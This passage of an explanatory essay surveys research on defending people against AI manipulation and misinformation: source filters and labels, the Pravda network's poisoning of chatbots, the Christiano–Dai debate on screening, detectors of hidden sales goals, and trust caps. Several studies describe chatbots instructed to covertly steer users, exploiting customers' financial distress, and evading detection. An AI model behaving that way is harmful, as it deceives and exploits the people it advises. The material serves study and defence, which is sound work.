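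A rival can also fail without colluding. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 language models sets of truthful social media posts, chosen to suggest rumors that the posts didn't establish. Some posts, for example, placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted such rumors more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted or another model reviewed their reports. A rival AI that sees only what the politician's assistant has selected could therefore confirm the accusation in good faith.

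How much a second system helps then depends largely on what it can see. The essay recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch one another's lies, and avoiding large memory banks shared across a government. The politician could also give the second system the original records before anyone shows it a summary.

### Following a claim back to its source

Tracing would have helped the politician a great deal by showing that seven reports were really one. Forethought proposes software that could do this for any claim a reader encounters. It would break documents into single claims, follow each claim's citations backward and estimate any unwritten links. It would also look for sources that cite one another in a circle, then show the reader the whole tree with a reliability score for each link. An AI answer without sources would count as weak evidence, which would encourage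 developers to build systems that show where their answers come from.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could accumulate as language models process one another's output. The tool would also be hard to start because it would be most useful once it covered a large share of what people read. Ruth can do a simple version herself by asking her accountant, "How do you know?" If the accountant relied on the same AI as her newspaper's article, the two count as one source. People often forget where they heard something, though, so she will sometimes get no useful answer.

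Tracing a claim to its original source can't show whether that source is accurate. Suppose Ruth follows a claim about a pension fund from her sister to a newspaper, from the newspaper to a report, and from the report to the fund's own figures. If the fund invented those figures, the claim is false even though every citation is genuine. The same happens when a chatbot accurately cites a website that someone filled with propaganda for chatbots to absorb. A complete trail may even make Ruth more confident than she should be.

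She can also be misled when every source is true, as happened to the models in an experiment by Hu and colleagues. Each post would have passed a check of its origin, because the mistake was in the connection between the posts. The researchers built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion. Showing its assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate.

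When models share a mistake because they were trained similarly, there is no citation to trace. As with Barnett's chicken experts, a trace would show two separate sources, but Ruth should count them as little more than one. She would learn more by comparing their past errors, because two sources that repeatedly make the same odd mistake probably have something in common, while two that are both right may each have checked.

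When the original source is wrong, someone has to look at the facts again. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) applies this to teams of AI agents that discuss a patient's case. It advises doctors to give a later agent's agreement little weight unless that agent has rechecked the source material and added something new. For Ruth's hip, that means finding a second surgeon who will examine the X-ray before reading the first surgeon's letter.

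## Does filtering by source work in practice?

Ruth's software blocks everyone who isn't on her list. Most source filters that researchers have tested on people instead label a message and let the reader decide what to do.

### Labels on news sites

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who rate news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Its browser extension shows a green shield beside links to sites that score at least 60 and a red shield beside links to lower-scoring sites.

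Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension on a broad sample of Americans in summer 2020. They offered a randomly chosen part of the sample an incentive to install it. They surveyed 3,337 people about three weeks later and also tracked the web browsing of 968. On average, they found no change in how much unreliable news people read, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

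Most participants had little room to improve their choice of news sites, since more than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked hadn't visited any unreliable ones in the weeks before the experiment. The typical participant also spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the main places where the shields appear.

The results were better for the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. The average score of the sites they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers had learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the group included only about 97 of the 968 participants, some of whom never had the extension. If the effect is real, it would barely change the average for all participants,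 so the labels could help the few readers who need them even if they don't help most readers.

Readers may also fail to notice labels. In two online experiments reported in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022), labels on news stories attracted little attention and didn't change how credible the stories seemed. But *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* found that people in a realistic simulation of social media were better at telling true claims from false ones when they had information about the source's credibility.

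Labeling only some items can backfire, because readers may assume someone has checked the rest. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* describes an MIT study in which warnings on some false articles led people to find unlabeled articles more credible. Ruth could make a similar mistake if her software flagged known frauds and she assumed everything else was safe.

### Ratings by ordinary readers

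Hiring professionals to rate news sources costs money, but ordinary people can do some of the same work. In two experiments published in 2019, 1,980 Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sources: mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites, and sites that published blatantly false stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every source in the other two groups.

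The ratings became much less accurate when the researchers left out people who didn't know the source. Many participants evidently distrusted sites they had never heard of, which helps against fake newspapers but would count equally against a good new one. The high correlation may also come mostly from the large differences between the three groups, so it doesn't show that a crowd can tell which of two respectable newspapers, or two pension advisers, is more accurate.

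Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain by giving false ratings. That would change if a social network used the ratings to decide what millions of people see. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2019) examines this problem and treats identifying good sources as the hard part of such a system. A platform that let anyone rate would also need a defense against Sybil identities.

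### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Such a notice identifies the type of sender, which readers could use to discount the message, but in experiments people mostly don't.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the effect differed between the groups by only about a point, which could easily be chance.

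Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Both findings may be right, because people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it.

In a newer experiment, a chatbot persuaded people less when they saw its instructions, but not when they saw only an AI label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.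 Their opinions moved by 6.3 points.

The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they had been talking to an AI; at least 98% knew even without a label. They didn't know what the AI was trying to do, and telling them cut its influence in half.

Disclosure works only if the persuader hands over its real instructions. A manipulator could leave out the instruction about hiding its goal, or publish harmless instructions and use different ones. Disclosure would also hurt honest campaigns, since participants who saw the instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

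Naming a commercial interest had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the e-books in a large catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose a book from the catalog. The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
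|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% is small enough to be chance. Many participants may have had no reason to care about the word "Sponsored", since people see it every day and a sponsored novel may still be enjoyable. Ruth might take more notice of such a label on a pension product, but she would be unlikely to spot the influence without one. When the chatbot was trying to hide its intent, fewer than 15% of participants noticed any bias.

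### Do people adjust to an AI advisor's record?

A track record protects people only if they act on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do, using two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's initial answer.

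The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, and the fifth question was one they were unsure about. The third had 420 participants. About half talked with an AI, and the rest received only a one-line hint. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a false answer. The table shows how often participants ended up with the AI's answer to the fifth question.

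| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate advisor much more. Without this feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference. Even with feedback, 61% of participants in the first experiment followed an advisor that had just been wrong all four times. The beta formula gives such an advisor a score of 1/6, so on a question with two answers, these participants would have done better to choose the answer it didn't recommend.

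The third experiment is also a small test of strategic honesty. An AI that had told the truth four times talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer, even though they had been about 95% sure of those answers on average. The researchers had picked the four earlier questions so that each participant was confidently wrong on two of them, and the feedback showed participants these mistakes. By the beta formula, participants' own confident answers scored 1/2 and the advisor scored 5/6. Trusting the advisor was sensible given this evidence, but a manipulator could have arranged the evidence in advance.

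In a fourth experiment, with feedback, 263 people got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. A GPT-5 advisor that had been right all four times won people over on the fifth question 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap that could be chance. Before the advisors had any record, GPT-5 won 83% of first disagreements, while humans won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start out trusting an AI advisor and lose that trust only when they see it make mistakes.

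Participants were also poor at working out why an advisor had been wrong. After a series of false answers, they thought it about equally likely that the AI had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Ruth would want to respond differently in the two cases, because she could still ask an assistant about other subjects if it was merely bad at physics.

Other experiments also suggest that people need feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who immediately found out whether an AI had been right gradually learned how much to rely on its stated confidence. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes no such feedback. Its 205 participants saw 40 answers from an AI, 30 of them wrong, each with a plausible explanation. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

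In about 65% of cases, the explanation was the main reason for participants' level of trust. Average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, so the explanations were almost no help in telling them apart. People who relied on their own knowledge did better, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones on biology and medicine, and on business. These subjects are close to the ones Ruth most needs advice on.

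Participants trusted an answer almost equally whether the previous one had been right or wrong. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell after participants detected a run of wrong answers. But the researchers counted a wrong answer as detected when the participant gave it a low trust score, so the result may partly mean that distrustful people stayed distrustful.

### The Pravda network

Software can apply a source filter to every page it reads, even when a person would get bored or distracted. Chatbots that search the web especially need one, because propagandists have begun writing material aimed at them.

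The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of more than 200 websites. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes it as a Russian operation to plant propaganda in chatbots' answers. The network uses AI to publish an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. These repeat 207 false claims, with about 18,000 articles for each. One was that German chancellor Friedrich Merz had staged drone incidents at airports to build support for military spending. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots whether this was true, several confirmed it and cited Pravda sites.

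This is a good case for filtering by source, because a list of about 200 names can exclude all 3.6 million articles without anyone reading them. Kamvar and colleagues made the same argument about file-sharing networks.

NewsGuard tested the idea with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. Ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time. A system that NewsGuard had supplemented with its own data never repeated them. NewsGuard sells this data to technology companies, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

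The test is also weaker evidence for source filters than it appears, because the protected system had two defenses. One used NewsGuard's ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep out unreliable sites. The other compared prompts and answers with a list of known false claims and supplied NewsGuard's rebuttal whenever it found a match. This second defense is a form of message screening that could have produced much of the result by itself, and it works only on claims that somebody has already rebutted. Also, by the rule of three, a system that makes no mistakes on 30 prompts could still have an error rate of about 10%.

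Independent researchers have measured how often chatbots repeat such claims, but they don't seem to have rerun NewsGuard's test with the source ratings alone. Their estimates vary widely. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found false claims in only 5% of answers. Pravda sites appeared in 8%, mostly because the chatbot was debunking them. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

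The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, which researchers call data voids. GDI deliberately asked about such subjects, and it also counted claims that were contested but not clearly false. Thousands of reliable articles can easily outweigh a few bad ones, but a chatbot that finds only propaganda may repeat it.

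A source filter could help most in a data void, provided that the chatbot says so when the filter leaves it with no sources. NewsGuard's system sometimes did this, answering that it had found no evidence from reliable sources. But the only other source on the subject may be a small, honest local website that a rating company has never reviewed.

Propagandists can also get around a list by changing names or by placing their claims on sites that look respectable. The think tank Demos warns of the second method, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group. About one in six answers supported or reinforced the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. A filter that blocks only known propagandists will let a new website through, and admitting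 only sites with a good rating would prevent this but also keep out new honest publishers.

Even a simple list of blocked sources has no effect unless someone applies it. The European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, and it has also sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice. But The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets.

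### Who chooses the list?

A reader can ignore a red shield, and the study by Aslett and colleagues suggests that many do. A filter that removes a source before anyone sees it also protects people who ignore labels, but its mistakes are harder to find. A reader can still open a wrongly labeled article and judge it, but if Ruth's assistant silently drops the article, she won't know there was anything to check. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people corrected their trust only when they learned the right answers, and a hidden filter can keep people from learning them.

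Whoever controls a source filter has a great deal of power over what people learn. The company behind the assistant is the obvious candidate because it already decides how the assistant searches, but it may have products to sell. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, changing a chatbot's instructions more than doubled how often people chose the favored books. A company could favor some publishers just as quietly.

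An outside rating company has less reason to favor a particular product, and NewsGuard publishes its criteria. But someone still has to choose the cutoff score. At the time of the browser experiment, more than 41% of the sites NewsGuard had rated fell below its threshold of 60. When ratings appear as labels, a site that scores 59 instead of 61 gets a shield of a different color. If a chatbot used the same threshold to filter its sources, millions of people might never see that site's content.

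The choice of rater may matter less than people fear, at least for news. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) found in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that different lists of ratings largely agree. This agreement is reassuring for the clearest cases, but raters who look for the same signs of good journalism will tend to make the same mistakes.

Governments can also make lists and force companies to use them. A ban on a hostile state's broadcasters is fairly easy to defend, but a government that can remove foreign propaganda from every chatbot could also remove its domestic critics. Public ratings don't give this power to any one institution, though they need protection against false identities and organized voting. Ruth could also choose her own sources, but she can't assess 35,000 publishers.

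She could reasonably choose the raters and let them judge individual sites. She would need an assistant that lets her switch between lists and shows her what each one removes. If she saw that it had left out eleven articles about her pension fund, and on whose advice, she could open two or three and see whether she agreed.

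## Can screening messages or capping influence fill the gaps?

However well Ruth chooses her raters, a source filter will let in honest sources who have been misled and hostile ones who have behaved well so far. Message screening could catch some of their misleading messages. Ruth could also limit how much any one advisor can influence her, so that a hostile one does less damage.

### A bubble, or something better?

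Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed message screening in 2021, in comments under *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano's fictional account of a society that handles AI fairly competently and still loses control of it. Dai asked what kept the people in the story from going collectively insane when nations, factions and individuals could bombard one another with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that the AI systems were still good enough to defend people, most of whom would never encounter such material. Dai asked how they could avoid it, except by retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and blocking everything from outside, which is roughly how Ruth lives.

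Christiano said he had no short answer, but he described several protections. He wouldn't pay attention to random messages from strangers, and attackers usually couldn't force him to. He compared this to physical safety, where people mostly deal with objects and places that someone is legally responsible for, rather than living in sealed rooms. Automated systems would screen most messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended, so he could decide whether to read them. People who wanted his attention would normally have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for what he would, on reflection, consider harm.

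He didn't think any of this required absolute trust in anyone. He rejected the idea of trusting people because they aren't clever enough to manipulate others. That reasoning would only hold if they had no good AI advisors. Ruth trusts her sister partly because her sister has never been a schemer, which is less reassuring if an AI now helps write her sister's messages.

A deposit can deter attackers even if screening catches few of them. Suppose a fraudster earns $12,000 from one in a thousand people it writes to, or $12 per message on average. If screening or a later complaint exposes one message in ten, any deposit above $120 makes the campaign unprofitable. An honest sender who wrongly loses the deposit once in 10,000 messages would lose about a penny per message on average.

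Deposits work much less well against someone Ruth already trusts. An advisor with a one in three chance of talking her into the same deal expects to earn $4,000 from a single conversation, so at the same detection rate the deposit would have to exceed $40,000. Hardly any honest friend would risk that much to talk about pensions. Legal liability requires no money in advance, but it deters only people whom a court can find and who can afford to pay.

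Christiano expected people to vary in how careful they were, as they do with computer security. He thought the most easily manipulated would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future for a while, and that many would return later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. This is a large concession, because those people might include much of the public. He also said the whole problem may be too hard for civilization to cope with, although it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

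### Can a defender recognize whatever an attacker can write?

Christiano's case for screening depends on the defender being as capable as the attacker. To manipulate Ruth, an attacker has to predict that a message will get her to do something for a reason she would reject. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn her. This is clearest when an attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, since the defender would expect the same effect.

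Once the defender recognizes an attack, its response should depend on the kind of attack. If a message would lead Ruth to a false belief, her software could explain the error. If it contains a threat, the software could help her stick to the policy on threats that she would choose when calm. Christiano named one big caveat, that the defender holds "the position of the interior", presumably meaning that it has to guard on every side. He thought other advantages, such as deposits, partly made up for this.

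Dai replied with a harder case. An attacker tells an AI assistant to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, to convert him to some religion, ideology or moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends. The assistant also tries to keep Christiano's AI from noticing. Each message looks like part of a normal conversation about ethics. The conversation may lead to a false conclusion, but neither Christiano nor his AI can detect the philosophical error unless someone has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

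Wei Dai imagined a filter that might model what the real Wei Dai would say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it, Dai's own AI might warn that doing so would raise the risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to fix them, because any proposed correction could look like another attack.

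Screening can keep an argument from reaching someone without blocking any message. Suppose Ruth's sister comes to believe, after long thought, that she should give away most of her savings. Her assistant tells her that Ruth's software will probably treat the idea as a sign of manipulation, so she doesn't mention it to Ruth. Ruth never hears an argument she might have found convincing, and her software has no record of rejecting it.

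Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind. He preferred to look directly at the effects of what someone says instead of guessing whether the speaker is malicious or has been compromised. In his simple model, Ruth's AI tries to act on X, the judgment she would reach after ideal reflection. It can't observe X, so it uses X′, the opinion she actually reaches, to form X″, its best guess at X. An attacker sends her a message to distort X′ and, through it, X″.

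If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push X″ in any particular direction. Suppose both know that a certain message makes people 20 points more favorable to a policy, regardless of what they would conclude on reflection. When Ruth's support rises by 20 points after she reads it, her AI learns nothing about X, so it doesn't change its guess or what it does for her.

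Christiano listed several reasons reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal reflection, and an AI that defers to Ruth does more than treat her opinions as evidence. Other people's behavior is also evidence, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

This last difference matters in Dai's example. Suppose the attacker's AI thinks of ten things a normal person might say next and always sends the one that most favors its conclusion. Ruth's AI can tell which conclusion each remark favors, but it can't see the nine the attacker's AI discarded. Christiano thought the defender would notice a pattern after a few instances, because the errors would keep favoring the same conclusion.

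A rough calculation supports him if the defender knows how persuasive ordinary remarks are. A remark chosen as the most persuasive of ten then typically multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 4. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of honesty, manipulation becomes more likely than honesty after about four such remarks. If the attacker chooses the better of only two, each remark multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and reaching the same point takes about 24 remarks. But a sincere friend who believes the same conclusion would also keep favoring it, so the pattern can show that someone is arguing for a conclusion but not whether they are honest.

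Christiano conceded that a defender might be unable to tell whether a remark was surprisingly persuasive or good reasoning led that way. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things other people know but Ruth and her AI don't, or when the AI has to defer to a discussion that includes other people. He also accepted that in a case like Dai's, his proposal would look much like the filter Dai had described. That makes it harder to dismiss Dai's worry about filters determining which changes of mind are acceptable.

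His remaining answer was to put off the hardest moral questions until the period of rapid technological change ended. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would instead keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. Waiting also doesn't help Ruth with questions she has to answer now, such as how to vote.

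### Can software spot a hidden goal?

Researchers have since tested whether software can recognize manipulation in a conversation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models advise customers of fictional companies. They noted which of two options each model recommended by default, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money worries as a reason to choose the voucher.

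Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 exploited distress or money worries that customers had mentioned. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could tell sales pitches that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary ones. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, when simply asked, were right about 62% of the time. On replies from Gemini models, including its own, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 58% of the time. A much smaller model trained on thousands of examples was right 85% of the time on Gemini replies, though none of its training examples came from Gemini.

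This complicates the argument from parity. Gemini 3.6 Flash was exactly as capable as one of the manipulators and still did little better than chance, so a model that can write a manipulative message can't necessarily recognize one. The trained model's results show that a defender can catch up with few resources if it has examples to learn from.

How much the screener knows also seems to matter a great deal. To label the examples, the researchers used two other AI models that had been told which option the company wanted to promote. When the two models agreed with each other and two human annotators also agreed with each other, the AI labels matched the human ones 96% of the time. Christiano's simple model likewise assumes that the defender knows what the attacker knows, but Ruth's software usually wouldn't have that information.

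The gap is widest when software must detect whether a company gave the assistant a hidden goal. The table gives trained detectors' scores on replies from nine openly available models. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a reply with the feature higher than one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| How the assistant promoted the option | Does it exploit the customer's situation? | Did the company set a goal? |
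|---|---|---|
| Openly | 89% | 95% |
| Like a caring friend | 87% | 88% |
| Like a neutral advisor | 89% | 61% |
| With plain facts only | 91% | 48% |

The human annotators also struggled with the neutral style, correctly judging 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 replies. Training the detectors on several styles raised their score from 53% to 84% on neutral-sounding replies from the GPT and Gemini models. But the detectors still did worse on styles missing from their training, and an attacker can always try a new one.

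The bottom row is close to Dai's example. An assistant trying to sell Ruth a pension can choose true and relevant facts that favor the pension, and its reply may be indistinguishable from honest advice. If she tells it she is anxious, her software may catch the assistant using her anxiety against her. But the detectors missed 15 to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8 to 16% for customers who had said the opposite, possibly because kind replies also mention the customer's troubles.

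### Do warnings protect people?

A tool that recognizes manipulation also has to change what people do. The most encouraging result comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface called DISARM for conversations with a manipulative chatbot. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that it could be manipulative. Tags under its replies then label the pressure it is using as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlights the manipulative phrase and explains how it works and what hidden aim it may serve.

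In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had instructions to secretly steer them toward something harmful, such as risky investments. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Those with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

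However, DISARM didn't have to detect anything, because the interface took its tags from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't hand over its plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two of the researchers, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, so even people who study manipulation found it hard to say which tactic a reply used.

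The chatbot was manipulative in both groups, so the experiment also can't show whether people with DISARM would still listen to an honest advisor. A warning that made them reject all advice would have produced much the same result. Although the tool protected people's beliefs, they confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in twenty messages, and about 40% of their messages contained no resistance.

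In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested warnings from a real classifier. Their tool is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects flattery, favoritism toward a brand or certain other tactics. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. People followed 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions without the tool and 53.7% with warnings they could dismiss. When the chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, half of the people without the tool chose it, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

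Other versions of the tool, which briefed people in advance or made them write a response to each warning, had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Each version had only 30 participants, so the ranking of the versions isn't reliable. People rarely noticed the manipulation themselves. They could click a flag beside any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

The screener also flagged too many replies. In the most successful version, it missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and flagged about four of the other 18 replies. At that rate, it would flag an honest assistant about six times in a conversation of the same length. Some of the extra flags in the test may have been justified, because the chatbot occasionally used a manipulative tactic nobody had planned, but human reviewers found this in only about 2% of the replies meant to be neutral. Ruth would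 probably learn to ignore a screener that flagged her honest assistant every day.

General warnings don't require a detector, but their results are mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings cut the effect of AI political persuasion by 48% across its experiments. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels about a flattering AI changed what people thought of it and left them just as susceptible to its advice. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a label doesn't change.

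Telling people an advisor's goal seems to help more than telling them it is an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people only that they were talking to an AI, they could rule out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points, but disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's aims. Participants in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues found the "Sponsored" labels less informative than the explanation they received afterward, which told them that the study was about manipulation.

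### Limiting how far advice can move someone

Ruth may have to act on advice even when neither she nor her software can tell whether it is manipulative. Two economists work out how she could do this in *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026). In their model, an advisor reports truthfully with a known alignment probability, α. Otherwise, the advisor is as harmful as possible. Ruth chooses a rule σ that says what she will do after each possible message, and she wants the rule with the highest value of

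U(σ) = α × E[payoff with an honest advisor] + (1 − α) × min_β E[payoff with a hostile advisor who uses strategy β]

E is the average, and min_β means the hostile advisor picks the strategy that hurts her most, given her rule. She may also combine the advice with information of her own.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule has a "trust region". Ruth takes advice inside the region at face value. If the advice is more extreme, she acts as if it lay at the nearest point on the region's edge. Without this limit, a hostile advisor would gain the most from extreme claims, because those claims would move her the furthest.

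Suppose Ruth wants to estimate the probability that a company will go bankrupt, and her estimate will be scored with the Brier penalty from the forecasting contests. She starts at 50%, and an honest advisor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. A formula from the paper gives the following trust region.

| Chance that the advisor is honest | Estimates Ruth takes at face value |
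|---|---|
| 50% or less | None; she stays at 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 100% | All |

If Ruth is 90% sure of her advisor and the advisor says bankruptcy is 98% likely, she should act as if the advisor had said 76%. This hurts her when the advisor is honest and right. Dworczak and Smolin use the example of software that estimates the chance of cancer from a scan. Doctors would treat a near-certain result as strong evidence, but they would need further tests or a second reading before treating it as conclusive.

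The cap has to apply to the advisor's total influence on a question. If Ruth limited each message to 76% but counted every message as new evidence, three messages would bring her to 97%. Dai's patient attacker could then lead her to an extreme conclusion using only moderate remarks. She should also apply a single combined cap to all sources that rely on the same AI model.

### When is advice worth following at all?

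For true-or-false questions, advice is useful only if α is above one half. Suppose an advisor knows the answer, Ruth has no idea, and she only wants to be right. If she follows the advice, a hostile advisor will always mislead her, so she can count on being right only with probability α, compared with one half if she guesses. She can't benefit from a probably hostile advisor by doing the opposite of what it recommends, because a hostile advisor that expected this would tell her the truth.

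The threshold can be lower when there are more possible answers. Suppose Ruth is looking for a will in one of ten drawers, and her advisor knows which. If she guesses at random, she finds it 10% of the time. If she opens the drawer the advisor names, she finds it with probability at least α, so the advice helps whenever α is above 0.1. A hostile advisor can hide the truth by naming each drawer equally often overall, but with ten drawers this works only if honest answers are rare enough.

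In general, Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible answers. It reaches 1/N only if the advisor's information is rich enough and Ruth has enough choices. If the advisor knows only whether the will is in the top five drawers or the bottom five, the threshold goes back to 1/2. If Ruth can only say yes or no, the threshold is never below 1/2, however large N is.

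The threshold can also be much higher. Suppose Ruth can accept or refuse an offer that is equally likely to be good or bad. Accepting a good offer gains her 1, accepting a bad one loses 9, and refusing gets her nothing. An honest advisor who knows which it is tells her to accept only good offers, worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 on average. A hostile one tells her to accept only bad offers, worth 1/2 × (−9) = −4.5. Following the advice is therefore worth

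0.5α − 4.5(1 − α) = 5α − 4.5

This is better than refusing only if α is above 0.9. With two choices, a middle course is almost never useful. Accepting half of the recommended offers at random would halve both the gain and the loss, so she should either follow the advice completely or ignore it.

Ruth's pension is riskier still. If a good transfer would gain her $10,000 and a bad one would lose the whole $400,000, with both equally likely, she would need to be at least 97.6% sure of her advisor. Transferring only a tenth of the money would reduce her possible loss but not this threshold, because her possible gain would shrink in proportion.

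Insurance and liability do lower the threshold. If someone had to refund two thirds of Ruth's loss on the bad offer, she would lose 3 instead of 9, and the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. Deposits and legal liability can therefore protect her even when they don't deter anyone, as long as the money goes to her.

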